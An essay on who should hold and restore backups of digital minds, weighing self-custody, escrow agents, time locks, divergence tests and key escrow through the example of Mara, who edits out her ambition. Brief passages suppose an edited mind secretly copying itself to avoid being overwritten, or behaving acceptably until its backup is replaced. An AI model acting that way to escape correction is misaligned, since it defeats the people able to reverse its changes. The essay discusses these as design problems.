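# Who should hold a digital mind's backup and decide when to restore it

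## What a pre-edit backup is and what its custodian can do

A pre-edit backup is a complete stored copy of a digital mind, made just before that mind changes its own motives or values. A digital mind is a mind that runs as software, such as an emulated human brain or an AI system with interests of its own. If the change turns out badly, someone can run the copy to recover the mind as it was. The custodian keeps the copy, and whoever holds restoration authority decides whether and when to run it. One party may hold both roles.

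Digital minds remain largely hypothetical, and writers define them differently. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) counts any computer system capable of subjective experience. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026) instead uses observable traits, such as goals that stay consistent over time, a coherent personality and the ability to learn. Under either definition, custody becomes a problem if the system can change its motives and has a stake in what they are.

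Caviola and Saad asked 67 researchers, forecasters and other specialists in early 2025 when such minds would first exist, counting only those with at least roughly a typical human's capacity for welfare. The median estimate was a 4.5% chance by 2025, 20% by 2030, 40% by 2040, 50% by 2050 and 65% by the end of the century. Caviola and Saad warn that the sample probably over-represents people who take digital minds seriously. Respondents expected machine-learning systems to become such minds before brain simulations did. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues estimate in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* puts the first human brain on a computer a few decades away.

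Backups are possible because the whole state of a program is data, and machines copy data exactly. Copying everything that determines what a paused digital mind will do next produces a file from which the same mind can start again, once or many times. That file also contains the mind's motives. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023), the philosopher Nick Bostrom and his colleague Carl Shulman expect that electronic interventions could directly reprogram a digital mind's goals and reward systems. They list attractive uses for this control, such as breaking an addiction, sticking to a commitment and enjoying life more, as well as ways it could go wrong, including pressure from employers, coercion by governments and mistakes about what the change will be like.

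### Why an undo copy needs a keeper

A mind that edits its motives then judges the edit by its new motives, unlike a writer who cuts a paragraph and still has the same taste the next morning. Suppose a mind values achievement and would regard a quiet life as a loss. Once it removes that value, it finds nothing missing from a quiet life. Restoring the backup would bring back a craving it is glad to be rid of, so it leaves the backup alone, whether or not the edit was wise. Bostrom and Shulman describe users overlooking the drawbacks of a motivational change and then having no wish to reverse it, because "the new motives are self-protective".

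An outside keeper matters when an edit removes the mind's wish to undo it. Many edits would not do this. An edit that leaves a mind miserable, for example, gives it a reason to go back, so an ordinary undo button is enough. When an edit does remove the wish to undo it, the edited mind's contentment is weak evidence that the edit was good, because a bad edit of this kind would also leave the mind content.

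Bostrom and Shulman advise against making permanent changes early on that might mistakenly remove the will to reverse them. One possible safeguard they suggest is letting a mind's earlier saved states approve or veto later modifications. They offer these ideas tentatively and don't say who should keep the saved states.

The custodian also has to keep the right copy. In 1998 Doug Bailey suggested on an internet discussion list that a saved self should wake every day to judge its successor, and that each approved successor should overwrite the backup. In reply, Finney (1998) worried that something like a cult could draw a mind in by small steps, each acceptable to the previous day's self, until the stored judge was enforcing the cult's outlook. For a related problem, Bailey (1998) proposed in *Re: Mind Survival Strategies* that the original self should keep reviewing every later version. That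 remedy works only if the custodian never discards the original.

### Mara's backup

Mara is a digital mind who decides she would be better off without her ambition. Just before editing it out, she leaves a backup of herself with a custodian and instructs the custodian to restore it if she regrets the edit or can no longer judge it. Two years later, the edited Mara is content and asks the custodian to delete the backup, but a former partner asks the custodian to restore it.

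Mara's instruction contains two release conditions, which are events, fixed in advance, that require a custodian to hand over or restore the backup. She reports no regret, so the partner relies on the other condition and argues that she cannot judge the loss of her ambition, because judging it requires some of the ambition she removed. Mara replies that she remembers being ambitious, can describe what she gave up, and prefers the life she has.

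Both arguments go too far if taken at full strength. If losing the ambition is enough to make Mara unfit to judge its loss, then the release condition was met as soon as the edit took effect. She would have arranged for the edit to be reversed immediately, which she is very unlikely to have meant. But if present contentment and a clear memory are enough to defeat the condition, then a mistaken edit that removed her wish to undo it would almost never meet the condition, and the backup would be useless against the danger that most called for one. A custodian needs a standard of judgment between these two, and Mara did not supply it. She also did not say who decides whether a condition is met, whether "restore" means running the backup in her place or alongside her, or whether she may later cancel the arrangement.

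### Five powers over one copy

Saying that someone "has" Mara's backup could mean that they can store it, consult it, restore it alongside the current Mara, restore it as a replacement, or delete it. Different parties can hold these powers.

Storing a backup means keeping the copy intact, readable and safe from theft, which does not require the ability to run it. In Orion's Arm, a collaborative science-fiction setting, some cultures fear that backups will be kidnapped and activated, so they leave the decryption keys with trusted third parties, away from the databank. Likewise, a firm that holds an encrypted file without the key can lose or destroy the file but cannot decrypt or run it. Storage also costs money. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that it may be reasonable to spend on the order of 0.1% of the budget on preserving the states of today's most advanced AI systems.

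Consulting means running the backup for a while, asking it something, and stopping it again. The consulted Mara would wake believing the edit was still ahead of her, and would learn that two years had passed. Her opinion would be worth having because she still has the ambition whose loss is in dispute, but she would also have a large stake in the answer. Finney noticed that a self woken to judge, and facing its own overwriting, might be tempted to rule in whatever way preserved its train of thought. She might also object to having been woken at all. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, point out how easy it is to "resurrect" a digital person from a saved copy. They suggest considering a right to exit certain conditions permanently, with a ban on reloading copies that objected to being reloaded.

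Parallel restoration starts the backup while the edited mind keeps running. The edited Mara goes on living, which makes this option seem cautious, but two Maras then have a claim to the same name, savings and friends, and one may think the other is a mistake. Shiller finds it hard even to count individuals among systems that people can clone or fork. Banks and election officials would face the same problem immediately.

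Replacement stops the edited mind and runs the backup instead. In *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2026) imagines a gentler case, in which Shriya, a conscious AI person, dies in a parachuting accident and is restored from a backup five months old. She feels as if she fell asleep in March and awoke in August. She has to retake her knitting course and decide whether to honour a promise to lecture in China that she cannot remember making. The accident had already ended Shriya's running mind, but replacing Mara would mean stopping a mind that is running, content and opposed to being replaced, which is coerced reversion. People disagree on whether replacement ends the edited mind's life. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025) reports that some think deleting a branch of a person can be permissible so long as the memories persist.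 If replacement does end a life, a custodian has more reason for caution.

Replacement might be partial. *Beyond Memory* (2026), a technical paper on long-lived AI agents, defines restoration as the construction of a new state out of two older ones:

$$X' = \operatorname{Restore}_{M}(X_c, M_\mu(X_k)), \qquad \Gamma' = \Gamma_c$$

Here $X_c$ is the agent's current state, $X_k$ is the saved checkpoint, and $M_\mu$ is an optional conversion of the checkpoint into the current format. The mask $M$ lists the parts that return to their saved values, and everything else stays as it is. The second equation keeps the agent's present permissions in force. By analogy, a mask that covered only Mara's motives would restore her ambition and leave her two years of memories intact. The analogy assumes that motives are stored separately from the rest of the mind. Engineers can arrange this for a software agent,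 but it may not be true of an emulated brain. Bailey (1998) described a cruder version, in which the old mind receives selected memories from the new one, and recognised that the new mind's perspective would colour those memories.

No form of restoration can undo what a mind has already done in the world. *Beyond Memory* makes this point about agents restored from a checkpoint. Whatever the edited Mara signed, sold or said in two years would stand, and a restored Mara would have to live with it.

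Deleting the backup permanently ends the custodian's other four powers if no other copy exists. Schwitzgebel holds that a villain who secretly deletes Shriya's backup has wronged her by putting her at risk, even if she never needs the backup or learns of the deletion. Edited Mara is asking for the deletion herself, so any complaint would have to come from the Mara who made the deposit, or from the stored copy, if a stored copy has moral status.

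### Three ways custody can fail

The custodian may lose the backup through decay, accident or a missing key. Someone may restore it when they should have left it alone (wrongful restoration), or the custodian may leave it in storage when they should have restored it (wrongful refusal). Mara's partner is asking for a wrongful restoration if her edit was a good one. But if the edit was a self-protecting mistake, a custodian who defers to her contentment commits a wrongful refusal.

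Keeping extra copies of a backup protects against loss but can make wrongful restoration more likely. Suppose that over a given period each copy independently has a 10% chance of being destroyed and a 1% chance of being stolen by someone who would run it. Keeping three copies in separate places instead of one cuts the chance of losing every copy from 10% to 0.1%, but raises the chance of at least one theft from 1% to about 3%. Encryption makes a stolen copy less useful, but losing the key is then as bad as losing the copy.

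The standard of proof presents a sharper conflict, because a custodian who requires overwhelming evidence that Mara can no longer judge will rarely undo a good edit but will leave most self-protecting mistakes in place. Acting on slight evidence would catch more of those mistakes but also reverse more good edits. Better evidence would reduce both errors, but the most obvious source is the edited mind, and the edit may have shaped its testimony. The old self's judgment may also be unreliable. Bailey feared that an original self might not understand what was good about a later version, and so put an absolute limit on its own development.

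Waiting longer before deciding whether to restore a backup gives better evidence about the edit, but it also gives other people more time to form ties with the edited mind. The economist Robin Hanson objected that Bailey's daily review is too short to find out whether one likes a new version of oneself, but that after a week or a month the new version has friends, colleagues and clients who will not want to backtrack. Hanson (1998) added the case of two friends who change together in ways they both like, after which one old self disapproves and the other does not. Bailey thought this drawback was minor compared with the benefit of keeping his mind off a completely undesirable path, and proposed "rogue identity insurance" for bad deals that the discarded self had made. Such insurance might compensate a client, but it would do little for a friend whom the restored mind no longer remembers.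 Mara's two years are long enough for her to learn something about the edit and for other people to have come to rely on it. Her former partner may be one of the few who would welcome the reversal, which is a reason both to hear the partner's evidence and to give it less weight.

The edited mind will respond to whatever rule the custodian adopts. Badger (1998) asked why a contented new self that expected to be overwritten would not make a secure copy of itself. Bailey's answer was to give the new self only "provisional rights" until the review was over, without the power to set up its own gatekeeper. This prevents the copying, but it restricts every edited mind, including those whose edits were sound. Bailey also saw that, under his scheme, a new self that wanted a further drastic change could behave acceptably until it had replaced the backup, and then make the change. Any rule that allows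 deletion after a quiet period has the same weakness. If a mind spends two calm years and then asks to delete its backup, the custodian cannot tell from that alone whether it is content or was only waiting.

### Who might keep it

Nobody appears to have published a full theory of who should hold these powers. Most candidates come from analogies to institutions that look after property, secrets and people who cannot decide for themselves.

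The mind can keep its own backup, which leaves the decision with the person who has to live with it. An escrow agent, a neutral party who holds something on agreed terms, can restore the backup only when a release condition occurs. A trustee can use discretion in cases the terms don't cover. As a fiduciary, the trustee is legally bound to use that power for another's benefit. Other members of the copy-clan, all the copies descended from one original mind, can hold each other's backups and draw on their close knowledge of who the mind used to be. The state can act through a court or a public agency, with powers of inspection and enforcement that private custodians lack. Several of these parties can also share the authority, so that none can restore or delete the backup alone.

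## The case for the mind keeping its own backup

Under self-custody, the mind that makes a backup keeps both the file and the key that decrypts it, so nobody else can run the copy without the mind's help. Support for this arrangement comes from Robin Hanson's forecasts of an economy of emulated minds, which describe what a mind risks when it loses control of a copy, and from legal and philosophical work defending each person's rights over their own mind and body. Neither covers backups made before a mind is edited, so the case for self-custody is an inference from them.

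### What a thief could do with a copy

A thief can run a stolen backup, which makes it far more dangerous to lose than a diary or a medical file. Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, expects most brain emulations, or "ems", to fear that mind-theft will lead to torture, slavery, exposed secrets and lost investments. A thief can torture a running copy if it can suffer, and put it to work if it has the original's skills. The copy also knows the original's passwords and secrets. The lost investments are presumably the cost of training the em, which its backers cannot recover if a thief can offer the same skills for free.

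The theft of a single backup can do great harm because the thief can copy it many times. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) warned that an upload who lost one copy to pirates might end up with millions of enslaved copies, and that torturing an upload need leave no physical evidence. He thought uploads might prefer bodies with "skulls" rigged to self-destruct when someone broke in, and might hesitate to travel as data without strong cryptography. Depositing a backup with a custodian means sending a mind as data and then trusting everyone who has access to it. The owner may never learn of a theft, because copying the file leaves the original in place.

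Hanson also gives a reason to think slavery would be less common than this suggests. In his scenario, competition among copies drives wages down towards the cost of the hardware that runs them, so a slave owner who must still pay for hardware gains little. That would not protect a mind with valuable secrets, a personal enemy or rare skills. Thieves looking for a driven worker might prefer Mara's backup to the current Mara, since the backup still has its ambition.

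Self-custody removes the risk of a dishonest custodian, but it protects against outsiders only if the mind guards its machines at least as well as a custodian would. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, link the dangers of emulation to the balance of power between attackers and defenders in computer security. Their concern is geopolitics, but the same balance matters for a single backup. If attackers can break into almost anything, every additional copy adds risk, and a mind should let as few as possible out of its custody. If skilled defenders usually win, a specialist firm may protect a backup better than its owner can.

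### Rights over one's own mind

If someone else holds Mara's backup, she can't prevent it from being run, even if the custodian is perfectly secure. Hanson expects ems who can veto copies to feel stronger ownership of their existence. Defenders of self-custody still need to argue that ems are entitled to that veto, because Hanson is only predicting how they would feel.

Writers on cognitive liberty offer an argument for letting a mind keep its own backup. Ienca (2021), in *On Neurorights*, traces the idea of cognitive liberty to work in the early 2000s, including Sententia's definition of it as a right to control one's own consciousness and thought processes. On Bublitz's later account, it includes both a right to alter one's mental states with technology and a right to refuse such alteration. The right to alter protects Mara's edit, while the right to refuse counts against forcing her to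 revert, and so against giving an outsider the power to do so. Ienca and Andorno also proposed a right to psychological continuity, which would protect a person's identity and mental life from being altered by others without consent. Mara's former partner could answer that she did consent, in the instruction she left before the edit. Edited Mara would then have to explain why her present refusal overrides that instruction.

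Privacy is a separate reason for a mind to hold its own backup. Ligthart, Ienca and colleagues (2023), in *Minding rights*, point out that brain-reading tools can reach thoughts and intentions a person has never expressed. A backup contains all of them, and anyone able to run it could question the copy repeatedly, starting each time from the same saved state. Hanson suggests that courts in an em society might use archived copies to clarify what someone knew or intended. A mind that holds its own key can at least insist that others ask before running its backup.

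Ligthart and colleagues explain that the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights expressly protects mental integrity but protects mental privacy only implicitly, through other rights. They also cite Farahany's view that cognitive liberty is not absolute and that societies must weigh it against its drawbacks. All of this law concerns human beings, and courts would have to decide whether it covers software.

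Morphological freedom, the right to modify oneself or to refuse modification, extends the argument to the whole body. Sandberg (2013), in *Morphological Freedom*, derives it from the rights to life, liberty and one's own body. He also defends it on practical grounds. Individuals may make mistakes as often as governments and large organisations do, but their mistakes usually affect only themselves, whereas a central authority's mistake affects everyone under it. By the same reasoning, a custodian with a bad restoration policy could wrongly revert thousands of minds, while a mind that misjudges its own backup mainly harms itself.

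But Sandberg limits his argument to informed, consenting adults and sets aside "deliberate changes in the motivational systems of the brain" as a case where volition becomes problematic. Mara's edit is such a change. Sandberg is right that hard cases like hers don't refute the general freedom, but they do mean that his argument cannot settle who should hold her backup.

Sandberg's later *Morphological freedom and the limits to transforming the body* discusses basing this freedom on autonomy. Changes that undermine autonomy then contradict the basis of the right and fall outside it. Whether Mara's edit undermined her autonomy depends on what she lost. Removing ambition need not damage her ability to weigh reasons and act on them, but removing all interest in reconsidering her choices probably would. Sandberg also reports a survey in which 35–54% of students were willing to enhance traits such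 as reflexes, rote memory or mathematical ability, but only 13% would enhance empathy and 9% kindness. If digital minds share this reluctance, most of their edits may leave their central motives alone, and self-custody would be adequate for many of those edits.

What Mara can demand of others also depends on the kind of right she has. Sandberg describes morphological freedom as both a liberty and a claim, meaning that a person may change their body and that others have a duty not to interfere. Rainey (2023), in *Neurorights as Hohfeldian Privileges*, argues that cognitive liberty is better understood as a privilege. In the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld's scheme, a privilege is the absence of a duty to do otherwise. On this view, Mara would do no wrong by keeping her own backup, but the privilege alone would not oblige a custodian to return it. Even Sandberg's stronger version is a right to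 be left alone, so it would not require anyone to help her store the file.

A deeper problem with the self-ownership argument is that two versions of Mara can make it. Edited Mara says the backup is hers because it is a copy of her. The Mara who made it could say that she owned her mind too, and used that right to put the copy out of her later self's reach. If they are one continuing person, the question is whether she may bind her later self. If the backup counts as someone else, edited Mara's control over it looks more like guardianship than ownership, and a guardian has duties to the person in her care.

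### Lost keys and failed custodians

Bitcoin offers a rough test of self-custody. A secret number, the private key, controls each holding, and nobody can replace a lost key. Owners can keep the key themselves or leave their coins with an exchange.

Estimates of permanently lost bitcoin run to several million coins, out of a maximum supply of 21 million. These estimates are uncertain because a coin whose key is lost looks the same on the public ledger as one whose owner is holding it. The exchanges' failures are better documented. Mt. Gox, then the best-known bitcoin exchange, collapsed in 2014 and reported about 850,000 coins missing, of which it later found about 200,000. FTX failed in 2022 owing its customers billions of dollars, and a jury later convicted its founder of fraud.

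On these figures, lost keys have put several times as many coins out of reach as Mt. Gox did, so removing the custodian still leaves a large risk. That risk is spread out, because owners lose keys one at a time, while a failed exchange harms all its customers at once. The figures don't establish that keeping one's own key is more dangerous, since a fair comparison would have to account for how many coins people held in each way and for how long. Many early owners were also careless with coins that were then worth almost nothing, and few minds would be so careless with their only backup.

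A bad custodian of backups is more frightening than a bad cryptocurrency exchange. The FTX bankruptcy repaid most customers the dollar value of their holdings on the day the exchange failed, but no payment could replace a lost backup. Theft of a backup may also expose a second mind to abuse, even if the owner still has an intact copy.

A mind that keeps its own key also risks losing everything in one event. If the machine that runs Mara also holds her backup and its only key, a fire could destroy all three. Storing the encrypted backup elsewhere would protect it but not the key. In the fictional world of Orion's Arm, the Elmalthi people all die, and their backups survive for decades, but nobody can decrypt them. Mara could hide a second key, but she would have to ensure that someone could find it after her death but not before.

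### What a time lock can and cannot do

The more serious weakness of self-custody is that the edited mind controls the backup meant to check its edit, and may no longer want to use it. Suppose 100 minds make mistaken edits and 70 come to regret it. Those 70 can restore their backups if they still have their keys, but the other 30 won't choose to. Self-custody also prevents anyone from forcing a mind to undo a good edit, and a defender could reasonably accept some uncorrected mistakes in exchange for that protection.

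A time lock offers a partial remedy by letting a mind keep a copy that it cannot open until a fixed period has passed. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner described a version in 1996 that needs no custodian. The mind picks two large secret primes, $p$ and $q$, multiplies them to get $n$, and uses the following number to hide the decryption key:

$$b = a^{2^t} \bmod n$$

Anyone who knows $p$ and $q$ can calculate $b$ quickly. For anyone else, the known method is to start with $a$ and square it $t$ times, keeping the remainder after division by $n$ at each step. Each squaring needs the previous result, so a thousand machines would finish little sooner than one. A machine that performs $S$ squarings a second takes about $t/S$ seconds. Mara would have to forget the two primes after making the lock, which a mind already editing itself might manage in the same session.

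Setting the lock's length requires guesses about future hardware and, for a digital mind, a choice between calendar time and subjective time. Hanson describes "kilo-ems" that run at 1,000 times human speed. For a kilo-em, a lock of two calendar years would last 2,000 subjective years, and a lock of two subjective years would open in under 18 hours. A lock meant to give Mara time to learn whether the edit suits her should follow her subjective time, but a puzzle can only set how much computation is needed to open it.

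A time lock would stop Mara from reversing the edit during a bad first week. It would also help against extortion, because she could not decrypt the backup for a blackmailer on demand. But she could still delete the locked file, and when the lock opened, the key would go to the edited Mara. If her new motives still gave her no reason to reconsider the edit, the delay would not have helped. Preventing deletion would require a copy that she could not reach, and whoever controlled access to that copy would be a custodian.

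### When a mind has changed too far

Another response is to let a mind control its backup only while it remains similar enough to the mind that made it. In much of the fictional Orion's Arm setting, the running version of a person is the legal guardian of the stored one and may move or delete it, though most places treat selling the stored version as slavery. In some of the setting's cultures, the running version loses this guardianship if it diverges too far.

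The rule targets the danger of a self-protecting edit, but to apply it, someone has to turn many differences into one verdict. A simple version would score the change in each trait from 0 to 1 and add the scores after weighting them:

$$D = \sum_i w_i d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the change in trait $i$, and the weights $w_i$ add up to 1. Suppose an assessor weights 50 traits equally and finds that Mara has lost all her ambition but is otherwise unchanged. Her score is 0.02, and she keeps her backup under any plausible limit. If the assessor instead gives ambition a weight of 0.4, her score rises to 0.4, and she would lose the backup under a limit of 0.25. Mara is the same in both calculations, so whoever sets the weights largely decides whether she keeps her backup.

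Hanson finds it unclear whether em identity degrades gradually or in steps as copies diverge. If the change is gradual, any cut-off will treat two nearly identical minds differently. In Orion's Arm, even copies in identical surroundings slowly drift apart through ordinary experience, so under this test a mind that had never edited itself could eventually lose authority over an old enough backup. Counting only changes caused by the edit would avoid this, but after two years it may be hard to separate the effects of what Mara removed from those of what she has since learned.

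Edited Mara has an obvious interest in a low score, and the stored Mara, if woken to give evidence, might want a high one. An outside assessor would need to inspect both minds, which would considerably reduce the privacy that self-custody was supposed to protect. Another of Hanson's ideas might limit that loss. He imagines placing short-lived copies of two ems in a sealed "safe" that returns a single bit of information. Copies of an assessor and both Maras could likewise enter the safe, and only a yes or no would come out. Mara's secrets would stay inside, but so would the assessor's reasons, leaving her little basis for an appeal. The copies would also have to end when the examination did. Hanson expects ems to accept such endings as something they choose not to remember, but a stored Mara woken to defend her own existence might not accept hers that way.

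Mara could choose the weights, the limit and the assessor before her edit, when she knew which parts of herself she most wanted to protect. That would answer the objection that outsiders are imposing their own idea of who she is. But an assessor can remove her authority over the backup only if someone else can take control of it, so enforcing the test would mean she no longer had sole control.

### If Mara had kept the copy

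Holding both the file and the key, edited Mara could delete the backup whenever she wanted without petitioning a custodian, and her former partner would have nobody to ask for its restoration. If giving up her ambition was good for her, this is the best outcome available, because she keeps the life she prefers without having to defend it to anyone. If the edit made her miserable, she could restore the backup herself. But if, as her former partner fears, she made a mistake she can no longer recognise, self-custody would let her make it permanent.

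Mara could have kept the backup but gave it to someone else. She also asked to be restored if she became unable to judge the edit, which would make little sense if she trusted her later self to decide alone. Her choice is evidence that the earlier Mara wanted protection from her edited self, though it does not prove that the edited Mara is wrong.

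## The case for an escrow agent with fixed release conditions

An escrow agent acts only when a release condition occurs. Mara gave her custodian two such conditions and did not invite the custodian to use judgment. Firms already hold software in escrow, and the US government once tried to hold encryption keys in a similar way. Nobody has yet held a mind in escrow, so the case for doing so rests on an analogy with those two practices.

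Escrow is attractive because the agent does not need an opinion about what is good for Mara. An agent who admires ambition would do the same thing on the same facts as one who thinks it a vice. Mara could set the terms before her edit, while she still had the ambition, and know what would follow from each event. Other people could check the agent's conduct by asking only whether the event occurred. A custodian who decides case by case might slowly impose one view of a good life on every mind in its vault, while an escrow agent bound by Mara's own terms would have much less room to do so.

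### From deposit to release

Source code is the version of a program that programmers write and read. Customers usually receive a compiled version, which they can run but cannot easily repair, so they depend on the developer for maintenance. Under a source-code escrow agreement, the developer deposits the code with an agent, who releases it to the customer if the developer fails.

Escrow London's *Single Beneficiary SaaS Escrow Agreement Template* gives the developer twenty business days to deposit a complete copy and requires another after each new release. Mara's agent would need to have her complete deposit before the edit begins and accept no later updates, because they would contain the change the backup is meant to reverse.

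The agent or a specialist may then check that the deposit is complete and works. After that it stays in storage until someone claims that a release condition has occurred. In Escode's *IDG research*, an interview on the escrow firm's website, the lawyer Frank McGinn says the most common condition is the developer's insolvency, and another is failure to support the software. Some agreements also cover the death of a founder. SCL's *Investing in business continuity* (2003), a drafting guide for customers, suggests further conditions, such as the developer's cash falling below a set amount. An outsider can confirm events like these from a court file, a death certificate or a set of accounts.

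When a customer requests release of the code, the agent notifies the developer, who may object. One Iron Mountain clause in Law Insider's contract collection allows ten business days for this. If the developer objects, Iron Mountain keeps the deposit until both sides agree, the contract's dispute procedure settles the matter, or a court issues an order. If the developer doesn't object, the agent releases the code. McGinn warns in the Escode interview that the parties sometimes wrongly expect the agent to find out who is telling the truth.

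Suppose Mara's former partner claims that she can no longer judge her edit. The agent notifies her, she objects, and the backup stays in storage until a judge or arbitrator rules. The agent stays neutral only because someone else has to answer the hard question of whether Mara can still judge her edit.

Release by default is more dangerous for a mind than for a software company. A company that misses a letter still has its code, though it is no longer secret, but Mara could be stopped and replaced because she had changed her address. How long the notice period feels to her also depends on how fast she runs. Ten business days, or about two weeks, would last some 38 subjective years for one of Hanson's kilo-ems and about 20 minutes for a mind running at a thousandth of human speed. A clause for minds should adjust the notice period for the mind's speed and treat silence as an objection whenever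 release would stop a running mind.

### Deposits that do not work

Many software deposits are unusable as they stand. Escode's *Escrow verification services FAQ* reports that over 76% of the deposits sent for analysis were incomplete, 92% needed more input from the developer before they would compile, and 38% had no configuration or build instructions. Iron Mountain's *Results of CIO Survey Demonstrate Importance of Technology Escrow Verification* (2009) puts the incomplete share at 66%, while its *Product Profile* cites studies that put it at 80–90%. These figures come from businesses that sell verification, and deposits that customers send for checking may not be typical. The estimates of the incomplete share vary too much to give a reliable rate, but all are well over half.

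Verification can make escrow work. ASIS's *With It You Get Escrow* (2005) describes how a company called Trans World lost the developer of its custom software but had everything it needed to re-create the program, because it had paid for a thorough check. Escrow and verification together typically cost just under 5% as much as the code.

A digital mind's backup, like a software deposit, could be unusable because something needed to run it is missing. Developers often leave build instructions and other firms' tools out of software deposits, and a perfect copy of Mara would be just as useless without the emulator that runs it. Software customers can sometimes get help from the people who built the program. According to Escode's *7 myths about software escrow debunked*, more than half of the companies it spoke to about recent releases had hired programmers from the failed developer. Mara's escrow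 agent might have to ask the edited Mara for help, and she would rather the backup stayed off.

Escode's FAQ lists four levels of verification, each of which has a rough equivalent for a mind:

| Level | Test on software | Equivalent for Mara's backup |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | List the contents and look for build instructions | Check that the file, emulator and instructions are present |
| 2 | Compile the code | Load the file into the emulator without starting it |
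| 3 | Compare the result with the program the customer runs | Compare the file, bit by bit, with Mara's paused state before the edit |
| 4 | Run the program and test it | Run the backup |

The fourth test would wake Mara. If the tester stopped her again after ten minutes, they would have created a person with ten minutes of experience that nobody else shares, and would have to decide what to do with her. But without the test, the agent can't be sure that the backup runs.

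The agent could avoid this problem by testing the backup before the edit. It would pause Mara, take the deposit, and restart her from a copy of the deposited file instead of from her original state. If she wakes as herself, the file works, and she can go on to the edit without a second Mara ever having run. The agent would still need to keep a working emulator for as long as it kept the backup.

### Whether escrow is worth having

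In *Source Code Escrow: An Exercise in Futility?*, Mezrich (2001) argued that businesses may not need escrow because software has a limited life, escrowed code is rarely released, and more programs are open source, so their code is already public. He also found problems with how agents handle confidentiality, liability and indemnity, and advised buyers to be cautious.

SCL's guide, published two years later, attributes failed escrows to customers treating the agreement as a rigid standard form, to terms that don't suit their needs, and to poor management afterwards. Infrequent releases may become more frequent in a downturn. Out-Law News reported that NCC Group, another escrow company, made 150% more releases in 2009 than in 2008, which the company attributed to the recession. Without the number of releases, though, that increase doesn't show that they were common.

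In a master's thesis, *Software source code escrow agreement and legal obstacles of its execution*, Štorha (2020) argues that escrow often fails when the developer goes bankrupt, which is the situation that leads customers to buy it. The developer can refuse to consent to the release. Bankruptcy law then halts legal proceedings against the developer and voids clauses triggered by the bankruptcy, and the bankruptcy trustee may sell the code to someone else.

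Mezrich's point that releases are rare has little force for Mara, because she can't buy a replacement for herself from another supplier, and people insure their houses against fires that seldom happen. His complaint about liability is more serious, because an agent whose contract limits its liability to a year's fees would owe very little if it lost her. Štorha's warning would matter if courts treated backups as property. If the edited Mara then went bankrupt, her creditors might try to sell the ambitious Mara.

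### The Clipper chip

Key escrow applies the same idea to encryption, with an agent holding a key that opens someone else's data. In April 1993 the US government proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls strongly while letting police with a wiretap decrypt them. Blaze (2011), in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, explains how the government divided the power to do this. Every chip had its own unit key, $U$, and each of two escrow agencies held one share of it:

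$$U = S_1 \oplus S_2$$

The operation $\oplus$ compares two strings of bits and gives a 1 wherever they differ. If the shares are random, either one alone reveals nothing about $U$.

Each call used a new 80-bit session key. Before the call, the chip sent a 128-bit block called the Law Enforcement Access Field, which contained the chip's serial number, the session key encrypted with $U$, and a 16-bit checksum. Police could open this block with a key common to all the chips, read the serial number and ask both agencies for their shares. They could then combine the shares to get $U$, use it to decrypt the session key, and decrypt the call.

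In 1994 Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T, found a way to use the encryption without letting police decrypt the call. The receiving chip decrypted a call only if the block passed its checksum. It couldn't check the serial number or the encrypted session key, because it didn't have the other chip's unit key. A random block passes a 16-bit checksum about once in 65,536 ($2^{16}$) tries, so Blaze could feed guesses to a chip until it accepted one, then use that block to make the call. NIST (1994), the US standards agency, replied that government researchers had known this was possible and had accepted it because the method took "substantial time and trouble". Blaze considered this a very low barrier, even for the computers of 1993.

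Mara's agent could make a similar mistake by checking only that a deposit has the right form. Mara had no reason to cheat, but a mind whose employer requires a backup before any edit might deposit a file that passes this check and never runs. The agent could catch this by restarting the mind from the deposited file.

*The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 1997) made a broader case against government key escrow. It argued that giving a third party access creates a route to the data that the owner doesn't control, and gathers valuable keys in one place, making them worth attacking. Insiders may also abuse their access. Splitting a key reduces these risks but at least doubles the agents' costs, and the reassembled key is a new point of weakness. *Keys Under Doormats* (2015), by Abelson and many of the same colleagues, renewed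 the argument and cited the theft of records from the US Office of Personnel Management as an example of the harm that follows when many organisations rely on one vulnerable institution.

The danger of a central target also applies to stored minds, where the stakes are much higher. Suppose 10,000 minds keep their own backups and each backup has a 1% chance of being stolen. Thieves would steal about 100 of them. A shared vault with a 0.5% chance of a total breach would halve the expected number of thefts, but that breach would take all 10,000 backups at once. Attackers would also put far more work into the vault than into any single backup, so its defences would have to keep improving.

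Abelson and colleagues also warned that someone who obtained an official's signing key could forge requests for many other keys. They saw no good reason to deposit signing keys, because an owner who loses one can cancel it and get another. Mara can likewise change all her passwords after the deposit, although the backup's memories would still help a thief impersonate her.

Other objections from 1997 depend on what governments were demanding, which included access within two hours, at any time of day, without the owner's knowledge. Mara's agent could take weeks and tell her about every request. This would preserve the key owner's vigilance, which Abelson and colleagues called the first line of defence against misuse. They also accepted that owners may want a way to recover stored data that nobody can reproduce, and a mind's backup fits that description. But telling Mara about requests carries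 a risk that telling a file's owner does not, because edited Mara could use the warning to hide a copy of herself. A government might also order a private agent to hand over the key, even if the original arrangement was voluntary.

### Who pays the agent

The stored Mara cannot pay for her own storage, so someone else will be the agent's customer. In JURIST's *Law, Artificial Intelligence, And Science Fiction* (2021), the legal scholars João Marinotti and Asaf Lubin analyze an extreme version of this arrangement in the Amazon comedy *Upload*. In the series, a company called Horizen hosts dead people's minds, and living account holders pay for it. The account holders can delete, freeze or alter those minds, and the hero's girlfriend controls what he buys, wears and eats. Marinotti and Lubin conclude that the uploaded person is the product, who can cease to exist when the customer cancels.

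The hero accepted Horizen's terms while dying on a hospital trolley. Marinotti and Lubin explain that, under California law, unequal bargaining power alone would not void such a contract. The terms would also have to be overly harsh or one-sided, and they expect the courts in the series to find no such unfairness towards uploads, whom those courts don't regard as legal persons. The business model in the series gives a company little reason to protect a stored mind from the customer, though a comedy is not evidence of how real custodians would behave.

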